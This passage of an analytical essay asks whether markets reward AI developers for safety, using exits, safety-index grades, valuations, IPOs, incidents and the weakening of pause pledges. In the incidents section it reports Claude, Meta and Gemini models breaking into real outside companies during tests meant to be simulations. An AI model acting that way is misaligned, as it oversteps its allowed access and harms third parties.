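The losses spread beyond technology companies. According to AP, the S&P 500, a broader index of large American companies, fell 4.4 percent in its worst day since April 2025, and the Dow Jones Industrial Average fell 3.4 percent. This "correction," the term investors use for a loss of more than 10 percent, was small by the standards of the dot-com era, when the Nasdaq lost 77 percent.

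The reported causes of the selloff in tech stocks have little to do with how careful any one developer is. Borrowing had become expensive, and investors doubted that spending on AI would pay off. *Tech stocks are suffering their biggest selloff since Covid* (Oreskovic, 2026) links the selloff to voters' rejection of data centers two days earlier. The Democrats' victories in the midterm elections had also made pauses in construction more likely. UBS analysts estimated that such pauses could threaten around 30 percent of the data center capacity the United States was expected to add in 2028.

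CBS News' *Tech stocks slump after AI execs call for industry slowdown* (2026) reports that the Nasdaq dropped 147 points on a Monday in September after AI executives called for slower development. The drop suggests that investors think slower development would hurt profits. It doesn't show them punishing the most careful developers, because it was less than 1 percent of the index and hit technology shares in general.

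A fall in share prices makes it harder for a developer to raise money by selling new shares, though it doesn't reduce the cash the developer already has. Higher borrowing costs can also make rented computing power more expensive. Developers that still need outside money to pay for training are the most exposed. Google and Meta have large profits from advertising, and xAI has the backing of SpaceX. OpenAI and Anthropic have no parent company, although some of their investors are giant technology companies that may not want them to fail.

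This dependence doesn't track safety closely. OpenAI and Anthropic had the top two grades in the Future of Life Institute's safety index of late 2025, with Google not far behind and xAI and Meta well below. If funding dried up for several years, Google, xAI and Meta would have an advantage because they have rich parent companies. The market could then appear to select against safety when it was actually selecting for rich parents, with poor safety practices hitchhiking on that advantage.

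Anthropic may not fit this pattern for long. Lang and Uberti write that its filing for a stock market listing showed rapidly growing revenue and briefly improved investors' mood. Regardless of its safety grade, a developer that can cover its own costs has little to fear from a funding shortage.

None of the five exits can be blamed on the crash. Even Character.AI's bankruptcy came more than three weeks before the worst day, and its losses went back years. Developers that recently raised money can often keep operating for a year or more, so the effects of a funding shortage would probably not be visible yet.

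### Closest to wanton extinction

Wanton extinction fits the record best of Raup's three modes. Exits seem to have depended on whether a developer could pay for computing power and whether a richer company wanted its people or customers. Neither factor has an obvious connection to whether the developer's models are safe.

Of the five cases, only Character.AI supports the view that safer developers last longer, and it would probably have run out of money even without the lawsuits. None of the five clearly supports the opposite view, that the market penalizes spending on safety. That view could still be true if developers under pressure cut their safety spending instead of exiting.

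It is hard to rule out luck as the reason some developers survived and others did not. In the summer of 2023, Inflection and Anthropic had each raised roughly $1.5 billion, and both had well-regarded researchers and a chatbot. Within a year, Inflection had lost most of its team, while Anthropic had attracted billions more from Amazon and Google. Anthropic may have had better models or a better plan for selling them to businesses, but no one could have predicted which company would survive from the amount each had raised alone.

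Whether a company survives a big mistake seems easier to predict. OpenAI closed its video service Sora in March 2026 because it was expensive to run and struggled to keep users, according to InternetUA's summary. Character.AI's main product was also expensive to run, but the company had no other business to rely on.

The case for wanton extinction is therefore modest. It rests on five exits, three of which were part of the same rush to hire researchers, and on explanations that came mostly from the companies themselves. All five exits also happened in a boom, and as in mass extinctions, the traits that protect a company may change when conditions get much worse.

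## Whether customers and investors pay for AI safety

Too few AI developers have left the market to show much about selection, but selection also works through growth, so sales and funding offer a second test. The two largest stock market listings in history took place in 2026. CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026) reports that SpaceX, which owns xAI, raised $75 billion in June and Anthropic raised $81.3 billion in November. A leading safety ranking puts Anthropic first and gives xAI a failing grade, yet investors put enormous sums into both Anthropic and xAI's owner.

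### How the grades are made

The ranking comes from the summer edition of the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), which grades nine developers. The institute's staff collected evidence up to June 3, 2026, on 37 indicators across six domains. The indicators include whether outsiders can test a model before its release and how well the company protects whistleblowers. Seven outside experts, including the computer scientists Stuart Russell and David Krueger, gave each company a letter grade in the domains they knew best and chose how much weight to give each indicator. The institute averaged their grades within each domain and then averaged the six domain scores. A score of 4.0 is an A and 2.0 is a C.

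The institute is not neutral about AI. This nonprofit works to reduce large-scale risks, and in October 2025 it organized a public statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree it can be done safely. Endorsing that statement is one of the 37 indicators. But a pessimistic panel would probably lower every company's grade more than it would change their order, so the ranking is more trustworthy than the grades.

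A bigger problem is that the ranking rewards openness. One of the six domains is information sharing, which includes credit for returning the Future of Life Institute's own survey. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Z.ai returned it, and they have the five highest scores. If returning the survey were unrelated to a company's score, the two groups would match only one time in 126. xAI skipped the survey for the first time and fell from fourth place to seventh. Careful companies may be more willing to answer questions, but the institute acknowledges that it has trouble telling poor practice from poor disclosure.

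The overall score is also closer to a measure of a company's safety investment than of its safety record. The domain that comes closest to measuring that record is Current Harms, which covers reported incidents, privacy, military use and model behavior on standard safety tests. Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud each got a C− in that domain and Meta got a D−, although Meta scored higher than both overall.

### Counting safety staff

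Staffing is a second measure of safety investment, and companies can't improve it as easily by publishing documents. In *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t*, the Bloomberg columnist Olson (2026) estimated how many people work on safety at the leading developers and compared the investment in them to "a rounding error." Mentat's *Safety's rounding error* puts the number at about 373 full-time safety staff among more than 11,000 employees at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI, or 3.4 percent.

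About 200 of the safety staff worked at OpenAI and only two or three at xAI, which would leave roughly 170 for Anthropic and Google DeepMind together. OpenAI therefore seems to have had the largest safety staff, although Anthropic had the best grade. But OpenAI employs far more people than Anthropic, so the share of staff working on safety could be similar at the two companies or higher at Anthropic.

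As Mentat points out, the estimate doesn't settle what counts as a safety job. This matters most at a company like Anthropic, where someone who trains Claude to follow instructions is arguably working on both safety and the product. The estimate does agree with the grades about xAI.

Job advertisements show where developers want to grow. Epoch AI, a research group, found that over one year the share of open jobs that were in sales and related work rose from 17 to 31 percent at Anthropic and from 18 to 28 percent at OpenAI. One advertisement may lead to several hires or none, so these figures don't measure how many people work in sales. But they suggest that Anthropic, the highest-graded developer, was expanding its sales force at least as eagerly as OpenAI, its main rival.

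### Grades and valuations

The table sets the summer grades beside each company's owner and, where investors have put a price on the developer itself, its valuation.

| Developer | Score and grade | Grade in winter 2025 | Owner | Valuation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.66 (C+) | C+ | Public shareholders, with its founders holding most votes | $1.3 trillion (November 2026) |
| OpenAI | 2.28 (C) | C+ | Private investors and a nonprofit foundation | $852 billion (March 2026) |
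| Google DeepMind | 2.01 (C) | C | Alphabet | None of its own |
| Meta | 1.32 (D+) | D | Part of a much larger company | None of its own |
| Z.ai | 0.88 (D−) | D | Public shareholders in Hong Kong | Set by the stock market |
| Alibaba Cloud | 0.87 (D−) | D− | Alibaba | None of its own |
| xAI | 0.65 (F) | D | SpaceX | $250 billion (February 2026, at its merger) |
| DeepSeek | 0.47 (F) | D | Backed by the hedge fund High-Flyer | No market price |
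| Mistral | 0.33 (F) | Not graded | Private investors | €11.7 billion (September 2025) |

Most of the value of Alphabet, Meta and Alibaba comes from advertising, shopping and other businesses, so using their total value would make their AI work look far more successful than anyone knows it to be. Revenue has the same problem, because a parent company's accounts mix what its models earn with its other income.

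A rank correlation measures how closely two orderings agree, from −1 for exact opposites to 1 for a perfect match. With nine developers, it would have to exceed about 0.7 to stand out from chance. Only four in the table have a comparable figure for value, and their order by value matches their order by score exactly, a correlation of 1. With four companies, however, chance would produce a perfect match or a perfect reversal one time in 12. Z.ai scored higher than xAI, so if it is worth less than xAI was, adding it would lower the correlation to 0.9. Chance would produce a correlation at least that strong, in either direction, also one time in 12.

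The perfect match between safety scores and valuations is also recent. Tech Trenches' *Anthropic Kept Every Promise It Could Afford* puts Anthropic's value at $380 billion when it dropped a binding safety commitment early in 2026, less than half of OpenAI's value that March. Anthropic already had the higher safety score, but at those valuations the correlation between score and value among the four companies would have been 0.8. Within a few months, private investors had pushed Anthropic's value past OpenAI's, which changed the correlation more than anything either company did about safety.

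Even a strong correlation between safety work and funding would not show which came first. A rich developer can afford more safety researchers, and more staff to publish policies and fill out surveys. The developers with the most capable models also attract the most money, and they have the most reason to test for dangerous abilities.

### What Anthropic's shareholders paid for

Demand for Anthropic's shares was strong, and the company priced them at $83, above its announced range of $70 to $78. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic shares jump 34% at open in record Nasdaq debut*, reports that trading opened at $111.50. The shares closed at just over $97, and Stan (2026), in *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price*, notes that American stock indexes hit seven-month lows the same day.

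Reports of Anthropic's value differ widely. *Anthropic closes first day of public trading at $1.3tn valuation* (Bhuiyan, 2026) gives $1.3 trillion at the close, while Constantin reports that the opening price briefly put it above $2 trillion. The fall in price during the day explains only part of the gap. The same disagreement appeared before the listing. *Anthropic targets US$1 trillion IPO valuation* (The Straits Times, 2026) gave a maximum of $1.02 trillion, and *Anthropic’s IPO seeks up to $64.4B at a $1.4 trillion valuation* (Dina, 2026) gave $1.4 trillion for the same offer. Dividing the valuations by the share price shows that the lower ones are based on about 13 billion shares and the higher ones on about 18 billion. The larger count probably includes shares that employees and others have a right to receive later. On that count, Anthropic closed its first day at about $1.7 trillion.

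Investors bought Anthropic shares after hearing unusually blunt warnings from its own staff. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* describes how the Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon resigned in September and accused leading developers of "gambling with our lives." Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment research at Anthropic, backed Coxon and put the chance of human extinction within a decade above 10 percent. At the time, people expected the listing to value Anthropic at up to $2 trillion. The closing value was lower, but AI shares in general had fallen sharply since then, so the shortfall can't be attributed to the warnings.

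Shareholders also accepted limits on their own power. Anthropic's prospectus gives the founders 50.1 percent of the votes on most matters, and a separate trust, whose members have no financial stake in the company, generally chooses a majority of the board. Investors who feared that Anthropic would sacrifice profit for safety had good reason to stay away or demand a lower price. The shareholders' willingness to buy suggests that they don't expect safety to cost them much, but it doesn't show that they would pay extra for it.

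Anthropic seems to have judged its audience the same way. Mowshowitz thinks its prospectus plays down both the danger of AI and the company's willingness to make real sacrifices for safety. If investors were eager to pay for safety, a company seeking their money would probably advertise what it had given up.

Some buyers had other reasons to invest. The Milwaukee Sun's *Anthropic prices IPO at USD 83 per share*, citing CNBC, says a group including Google, Microsoft, Nvidia and AMD agreed to put in $26 billion. Google, Nvidia and AMD supply Anthropic with computing systems, so they gain when it grows, whatever its safety record.

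Shareholders also have little reason to price in harm to anyone else. Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI's risks to investors*, complains that the filing barely covers risks to the rest of the public. Securities law requires a prospectus to focus on risks to investors, so a buyer could read the whole document and learn mainly about possible losses to shareholders. Even those losses are hard to price. According to Nolan, Anthropic warns in its filing that the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophic AI accident.

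If investors pay for safety, they should value a safer developer at a higher multiple of revenue than a less safe one growing equally fast. *Anthropic Says Its Revenue Run Rate Jumped to an $81 Billion* (Ehsan, 2026) reports annualized revenue of $81 billion, so Anthropic closed its first day of trading at between 16 and 21 times revenue, depending on the share count used. OpenAI expects to list in 2027, which will allow a comparison, but two companies won't be enough to separate the effect of safety from those of growth, profit margins and everything else investors care about.

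### Safety, coding or an early start

The Straits Times' *Anthropic says revenue surged 1,100% ahead of IPO* (2026) reports revenue of $17 billion in the third quarter, up from $1.4 billion a year earlier. This growth could reflect the company's reputation for safety, but Anthropic also makes a very popular coding tool and started selling to businesses early. If one of those traits produced the growth, safety may have benefited from it without helping to cause it.

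Most analysts credit Anthropic's success to something other than safety. The CNBC report says the coding tool Claude Code drove much of the growth in 2026. Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) credits the company's lead largely to its early focus on business customers, a market that turned out to be lucrative. Anthropic did not have the same head start with the public, because it held back its first chatbot and let ChatGPT launch first.

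PitchBook's *Anthropic* (2026) also points to Claude Code, which it says has 54 percent of the business market for coding models. It argues that a lead on benchmarks loses half its value in six to 12 months, whereas customers who have built Claude Code into their software pipelines and compliance procedures find it hard to leave. That would help Anthropic, but it would weaken the theory that customers discipline careless developers, because a developer whose customers can't easily switch could let its standards slip without losing much business.

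The market-share figures call for some caution. AllMind's *Anthropic IPO Preview* traces the best-known ones to a November 2025 survey of 495 American business decision-makers by Menlo Ventures, which owns a stake in Anthropic. The survey put Anthropic at 40 percent of business spending on language models, up from 12 percent in 2023, and at 54 percent for coding. PitchBook's figure is identical, so it probably isn't independent confirmation. A market-share survey also doesn't show why buyers chose one developer over another. Buyers in Futurum Group's survey cared most about productivity and cost.

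Changes in Anthropic's growth over 2026 are more informative. The company had $33.24 billion in revenue over the first nine months of the year, according to the Milwaukee Sun, and Mowshowitz puts the third quarter at $16.8 billion, 45 percent above the second. Those figures imply about $4.9 billion in the first quarter and $11.6 billion in the second, so revenue more than doubled between those quarters before growth slowed abruptly in the third.

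Anthropic's safety grade was a C+ in both winter and summer, so it does not easily explain the sudden change in growth. Mowshowitz attributes the slowdown mainly to users disliking several new Claude models while OpenAI's had improved. The dispute over storing customers' data, which was about a safeguard, also played a part. This suggests that customers respond quickly to how good a model is. A steady reputation for safety could still have raised Anthropic's sales throughout the year without affecting when growth sped up or slowed down.

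Safety might also have helped to produce the coding ability. Olson notes in *Anthropic's secret weapon is its cult of safety* that Anthropic had about half of OpenAI's workforce, yet released coding tools that surpassed anything from much larger companies. Olson partly credits a culture obsessed with the company's mission. If people who worried about AI safety were unusually willing to work hard for Anthropic, safety contributed to its success even if no customer asked about it. But other start-ups have inspired similar devotion with no interest in safety.

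On balance, coding ability and an early start with business customers explain Anthropic's growth better than demand for safety does. But the evidence comes from a single company, where all three factors have been present almost from the beginning.

### What incidents have cost developers

If customers and investors care about safety, a developer should lose business after an incident. There were several chances to check this in the summer of 2026. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models broke into real outside systems during tests that were supposed to be simulations. CNN's *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing* (2026) and The Indian Express' *Gemini hacked three companies in first known breakout by Google's AI* (2026) report similar break-ins by Meta's and Google's models.

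Anthropic disclosed its four cases between July 30 and September 9, in the same quarter that its growth slowed. The unpopular models are a more obvious explanation for the slowdown than customers punishing Anthropic, and revenue still rose by 45 percent. Two months later, investors paid more than the asking range for its shares. The break-ins harmed outside companies, not Anthropic's own customers, so Klein and Leffler's theory gives little reason to expect customers to leave. Because three leading developers had the same kind of accident within a few weeks, a customer who wanted to avoid it also had fewer alternatives.

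Share prices are a poor guide to what an incident costs Meta or Google. Suppose a company is worth $3 trillion and its shares often move 2 percent in a day. An incident that cost shareholders $60 billion would look like an ordinary day's trading, even though a loss of that size would ruin most AI developers. There seems to be no published estimate of what the break-ins cost any of the three companies.

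The scandal over Grok's deepfakes is a clearer case of bad behavior by a product that the public was using. It must have driven away some users, but SpaceX still bought xAI and sold its own shares to the public in June. Those shares also included a stake in SpaceX's rocket and satellite businesses, so the listing doesn't show what investors thought of xAI. The experts behind the safety index, however, cut xAI's grade from D to F, and the Future of Life Institute found no evidence that it had a meaningful safety team.

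Lawsuits work more slowly, because a verdict can come years after the harm. The number of wrongful-death suits over chatbots has grown, and the defendants now include Google as well as OpenAI and Character.AI. OpenAI was nevertheless confident enough to file confidentially for a stock market listing. The suits may still prove expensive, and investors could be underestimating the damages.

The incident that appears to have cost a developer the most began in early 2026, when Anthropic refused to let the US Defense Department use its models for every lawful purpose, because that could include mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons. Nolan reports that in February President Trump told all federal agencies to stop using the company's technology. The department then labeled Anthropic a "supply-chain risk." In August a district court largely sided with Anthropic, ruling that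 the government had retaliated against it in violation of the First Amendment, but in September a divided appeals panel upheld the label. Anthropic has asked the full appeals court to rehear the case.

The developer lost revenue because a large customer punished it for its limits on use. OpenAI soon made its own deal with the department, as one would expect if developers lose business by showing restraint. *The Anthropic–OpenAI feud and their Pentagon dispute expose a deeper problem* (Goldman, 2026) treats the episode as part of a wider rivalry between the two companies.

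But the damage to Anthropic's business appears to have been small. The contract it lost was worth at most $200 million, well under 1 percent of its revenue for the first nine months of 2026. Revenue more than doubled in the quarter after the dispute began, and by the time Anthropic started the paperwork for its listing, its valuation had risen from $380 billion to $965 billion. Some people even rewarded Anthropic by downloading Claude, which reached the top of Apple's US chart of free apps within days, although downloading a free app isn't the same as paying for safety.

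The dispute may end up costing Anthropic more than it has so far. Anthropic warns in its prospectus that the dispute could seriously harm its reputation however the courts rule, and that customers may delay purchases, cancel them or demand extra protection in their contracts. A prospectus has to list such risks, so the warning isn't evidence that customers are leaving. The same stand would have cost a company selling to defense contractors far more.

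Anthropic could also afford the fight. Mowshowitz calculates from the filing that it had raised $141 billion and still had $131 billion, and that its cash flow was positive in the first half of the year. A developer with reserves that large can lose a major customer on principle and stay in business, while a smaller one that took the same stand might have run out of money before the first court ruling. However, Anthropic's finances are less secure than those reserves suggest, because it has also made nearly $900 billion in spending commitments, which it can meet only if revenue keeps growing.

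### Where safety and rank part ways

Many buyers and journalists follow independent rankings of models, so a developer might fear that a safeguard will move its model down from the top ranks. The Chinese developer Moonshot took that risk in October 2026 with Kimi K3.1 Pro. The Next Web's *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (2026) reports that the company removed material about cyberattacks from the training data. The model's score on a hacking test fell from 90.5 to 81 percent.

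*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) reports that, even with the safeguard, the model ranked first on December 3 among models that anyone can download, on an index from the testing firm Artificial Analysis. The safeguard weakened one skill that most users never need, which has little effect on a general ranking. This counts against the claim that safeguards always put a developer at a disadvantage.

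The sacrifice was also modest. Moonshot's previous model had scored only 33 percent on the same test, so the new one was still much better at hacking, though not as good as Moonshot could have made it. There is no sign that anyone chose the model because of what Moonshot had left out.

A higher-ranked model can also be less reliable. Artificial Analysis asks models factual questions and lets them say they don't know. It then measures how often a model gives a wrong answer instead of declining, counting only the questions the model doesn't answer correctly. The firm reports a rate of 59 percent for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra (*OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index*, 2026) and 4 percent for Google's lower-ranked Gemini 4 Argon (*Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1*, 2026).

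Suppose each model lacks the answer to 300 questions out of 1,000. At those rates, Astra would give 177 wrong answers and Argon 12. For a law firm or a hospital, that difference could easily matter more than a few points on a general test of ability.

A model can rank highly without guessing so often. Gemini 4 Carbon took first place in October with a guessing rate of 11 percent, though Artificial Analysis ran it at a lower effort setting than Astra, so the two rates aren't strictly comparable. Guessing is also different from the faults that could lead to a catastrophe, and a model that never guesses could still help someone attack a power grid.

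The figures fit less well with the argument that business customers make safety profitable. Daniela Amodei's main example was that businesses don't want a model that makes things up. Yet Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 guessed on 50 percent of the questions it couldn't answer correctly, and businesses kept buying Claude. They may check its answers, or use it mostly for code, where mistakes tend to show up as soon as the program runs.

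## Whether safety practices last inside the surviving firms

A shakeout that removed careless developers would make the industry safer only if the survivors stayed as careful as before. Suppose it closed xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral, the three developers with failing grades in the summer 2026 safety index. The unweighted average score would rise from 1.27 to 1.67. If each of the six survivors then slipped by 0.4 points, less than half a letter grade, the gain would disappear. This slippage belongs to the second term of the Price equation, and if it is large, which firms survive makes little difference to the industry's safety.

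Written safety policies are a convenient place to look for it, because developers publish them and usually date each version.

### Promises with a clause about rivals

Anthropic published the first of these policies, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* notes that the company promised to pause development as well as releases if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before a model reached the next level of danger.

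At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies agreed to publish similar policies, and four more joined later. METR, a research group that helped develop the idea, surveyed the policies in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) and found that 12 companies had published one by December 2025. All 12 policies described safeguards for released models, but only nine set conditions for halting a release and eight for halting development.

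By April 2025, some of the promises depended on what rivals did. That month, OpenAI announced in *Updating our Preparedness Framework* that if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, "we may adjust our requirements." Before making any change, OpenAI would confirm that the risks had really changed, publicly acknowledge the adjustment, and check that it didn't meaningfully add to the overall risk of severe harm. It also promised to keep its safeguards "at a level more protective." Fortune (2025) reports that the clause drew criticism, as did OpenAI's decision to make testing for disinformation voluntary.

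Anthropic had a similar clause in a footnote to the May 2025 version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy*. The main text committed the company to pausing training if a new model needed stronger security than it had. The footnote covered the case where a rival passed a danger threshold without equivalent protection. Anthropic reasoned that its own models would then add little to the total risk, so "we might decide to lower the Required Safeguards." The company said it would also acknowledge the danger and press the US government to regulate.

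If developers can see one another's safeguards, each of them knows under such a clause that cutting corners will bring no lasting advantage, because the others will follow. That might keep them all careful, much as the firms in Fudenberg and Koh's model hold back partly because their rivals would react. But if one developer doesn't care, the clause allows all the others to relax their safeguards too. That outcome seems more likely in an industry where several leading developers have published no safety policy.

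Anthropic also narrowed its security standard in May 2025, the same month it first put the standard into effect. The standard no longer required Anthropic to stop sophisticated thieves among its own staff. Anthropic said that the main danger at this level came from large numbers of people misusing a model, and that theft by a few employees would not add much to it. This explanation is reasonable, but a company that writes its own standard can always change it when it has to comply.

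### The rewrite of 2026

In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its promise to pause, and its new promises depend on what its rivals do. It still publishes recommendations for the whole industry, but its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect in July, says "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally."

| Situation | What Anthropic promises |
|---|---|
| Anthropic has or will soon have a highly capable model, and clearly no rival is close | To delay until it can make a strong case that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it loses its lead |
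| Every rival with such a model can make a strong case for its safety | To match or exceed their protection, and to delay until it can |
| A rival adopts a better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar cost | To try hard to match it, but not necessarily to delay |
| A close rival has weak safeguards | Nothing specific |

The last row isn't in the policy but follows from what the other rows leave out. It describes the situation most like the race models, in which a careless rival is close behind. Anthropic writes that it would "strongly consider" pausing even in cases its promises don't cover, which leaves the decision to whoever runs the company at the time.

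Anthropic mainly argues that if careful developers stopped while others went on, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace." The company concedes that this has not happened yet. In its announcement of the rewrite, Anthropic (2026) also says that the strictest safeguards it had introduced came at a reasonable cost. So the company gave up its promise because of competition it expected, before keeping the promise had become very expensive.

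Anthropic had reasons besides competition for easing its safety restrictions. It often could not tell from its tests whether a model had crossed a threshold. By early 2026 its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue that the risk was low, but the results didn't show that the risk was high either. Some of the later safeguards also looked impossible for any company acting alone. Anthropic cites a RAND report that describes security against the most capable state attackers as "currently not possible." Competition still mattered to one executive, who saw no sense in unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead," according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*.

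Zvi Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* reports that many close observers thought Anthropic had broken its commitments, and that some no longer gave any weight to promises from AI developers. In Anthropic's defense, a promise that a company would abandon under pressure protects nobody, and governments are better off learning early that it wouldn't hold. But admitting this also makes it easier for other developers to weaken their own promises.

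In July 2026 the Future of Life Institute reported that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped pledges to pause unilaterally if their models approached specified dangers. These four have the highest scores in the institute's index of safety practices. The lowest-scoring developers had made few commitments that they could weaken. Google DeepMind had meanwhile expanded its policy to cover manipulation, models with unintended goals, and the use of models inside the company.

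Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* reports that reviewers called the changes "moving the goalposts." The article includes a reply from only one company, Mistral, which was not among the four. Mistral objected that the index penalizes developers that let anyone download their models, and argued that such models are a check on a few companies deciding in private what is safe.

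### Practices that spread

Other safety practices became more common over the same years. OpenAI and Google DeepMind followed Anthropic in publishing safety policies, and some rivals later added filters like Anthropic's to block requests for help with biological weapons. Leading developers now routinely publish system cards, which describe a model's abilities, risks and test results, and many let outsiders test their models before release.

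Companies seem to have adopted safety policies for different reasons at different times. The first few policies came before any law required them, so imitation and public pressure are the most likely explanations. The Seoul summit then brought in companies as different as Amazon and the South Korean firm Naver. More recently the main reason has been the law, as California, New York and the European Union have all pushed the largest developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks. OpenAI wrote a separate Frontier Governance Framework to explain how its practices fit the Californian and European rules.

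The law may preserve weak promises better than strong ones. California's SB 53 requires a large developer to "write, implement, comply with" and publish a safety framework, but leaves much of the content to the developer. A company that promises less therefore has less to comply with. Anthropic and OpenAI both keep their legal documents separate from their more ambitious voluntary policies, which they can change more freely.

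There is little sign that customers caused safety practices to spread. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) gives more weight to hiring. When someone joins Anthropic because of a particular safety practice, Dario Amodei asks them to tell the companies they turned down. He writes that after a few candidates have done this, those companies almost always become more interested in the practice, and that customers and the media "sometimes" have a similar effect. Amodei has an obvious interest in this account, but it is plausible because AI companies compete hard for a small number of researchers. If he is right, competition for staff can improve safety even where competition for customers doesn't.

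The fastest case of one developer matching another's safety commitment took a day. On September 12, 2026, Dario Amodei promised outside evaluators lasting access to Anthropic, with desks, badges and company laptops. *Sam Altman backs Dario Amodei's call to slow down* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI's chief executive said the same day that his company would match the offer, before any customer or regulator had time to demand it. Anthropic has since begun working with such evaluators, and the White House has recommended similar steps for the whole industry.

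The practices that spread mostly involve publishing documents, filtering a few dangerous topics and allowing outside inspection. The pledge that weakened could have stopped a developer from training or selling its best model. This roughly fits the pessimistic view that competition weakens the most expensive safeguards most.

Almost every bivalve way of life outlasted extinctions that killed most genera, and published safety policies could similarly outlast most of the companies that wrote them. The pause pledge, however, faded at four companies while all four stayed in business, which has no real parallel among bivalves.

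### When people leave

If safety practices depend on the staff who insist on them, they can disappear when those people leave. Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic in September 2026 drew attention. Soon afterward, the leaders of Anthropic, OpenAI and SpaceXAI, the Musk company that makes Grok, called for slower development, according to ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026). Digital Market Reports' *OpenAI Safety Report Leader Resigns* (2026) reports that by early October David Robinson, who had led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, had also quit and called the company's culture "broken." OpenAI replied that it was strengthening its controls and slows down when it needs to.

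Two resignations are too few to show that safety teams are emptying out, especially since OpenAI alone had about 200 safety staff by one estimate. But in *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies* (2026), Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of modern AI, urged safety-minded employees to resign.

The effect of that advice would depend on how many people followed it. Suppose 200 of a company's 1,000 employees would object to an unsafe release. If half of them resign, the objectors' share of the staff drops from 20 to 11 percent, and the next unsafe release meets less resistance. But if the company fears losing all 200 and putting off recruits who hear about it, it may change its plans. The threat of resignation therefore puts more pressure on a company than resignation itself, and objectors who have left can influence the company only from outside.

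A takeover can change a developer's safety practices even if nobody resigns, because the buyer's rules usually replace the developer's. Most of Inflection's staff went to Microsoft, whose policy METR lists as having conditions for halting both release and development. Many of Adept's staff went to Amazon, whose policy had conditions only for halting a release. Aleph Alpha is joining Cohere, whose policy had neither kind of condition. These differences are in written policies, and there is little public evidence of what happened to the acquired developers' safety work after the deals.

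xAI's safety grade fell around the time of its merger with SpaceX, but xAI had also stopped answering the Future of Life Institute's survey, so the drop doesn't show that the merger made it less safe. Google DeepMind is a better example of what to ask after a takeover. Google bought DeepMind in 2014, and the institute still finds it unclear whether anyone there can stop a release without the agreement of senior executives.

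### Why rivals can't simply agree to slow down

If each developer is afraid to slow down alone, they could all agree to slow down together, but American antitrust law makes this risky. An agreement among competitors to improve their products more slowly looks a lot like an agreement to give customers less for their money.

Amodei raised the problem in his September essay. He suggested that the US government mediate talks between developers, or at least issue a narrow waiver for certain safety conversations. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, disagreed that developers had to wait, and said his company could work on safety without an exemption or new legislation.

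On September 18, four people who pay for chatbots sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI. According to *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026), they accuse the companies of breaking section 1 of the Sherman Act, which bans agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. They want an injunction and triple damages. The plaintiffs rely almost entirely on executives' public statements and have no leaked emails. They treat Amodei's essay as an offer and his rivals' friendly responses as acceptance.

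The plaintiffs also cite Amodei's request for a waiver as evidence that the companies knew they were taking a legal risk, and Altman's decision not to wait for one as evidence of intent. If courts accept this reasoning, asking whether it may cooperate on safety will increase a developer's legal risk.

The plaintiffs don't claim that the safety worries are fake. *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (Huamani, 2026) quotes their objection to "collective restraint" as a substitute for individual accountability. They don't oppose asking the government for regulation, according to Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026). In their view, a developer may slow down alone and lose customers to its rivals, but may not arrange for those rivals to slow down too.

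There are good reasons to be wary of an antitrust exemption. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees that commercial pressure can cause a race to the bottom but notes that the man asking for a slowdown runs the leading company. A shared limit on the pace of development could help the leading developers stay ahead, and so decide who survives a shakeout. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the request a ruse. Federal Trade Commission chair Andrew Ferguson has also questioned the companies' sincerity, according to Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield*.

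Some senators nevertheless tried to add an antitrust exemption for AI to the annual defense bill, as Gold (2026) reports in *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill*. Most of the antitrust experts who answered a question in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators on what the law already allows. The lawyer Evan Miller, in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, similarly thinks developers have more room to cooperate than the debate over an exemption suggests.

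Guidance could come fairly soon. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *The Prompt* (2026) notes that the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission are updating their 2000 guidelines on cooperation between competitors. But such guidelines don't bind the courts, so customers could still sue. Guidance would probably do more for joint testing and shared research than for an agreement on how fast to build new models, which is what worries the plaintiffs.

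### Pausing alone

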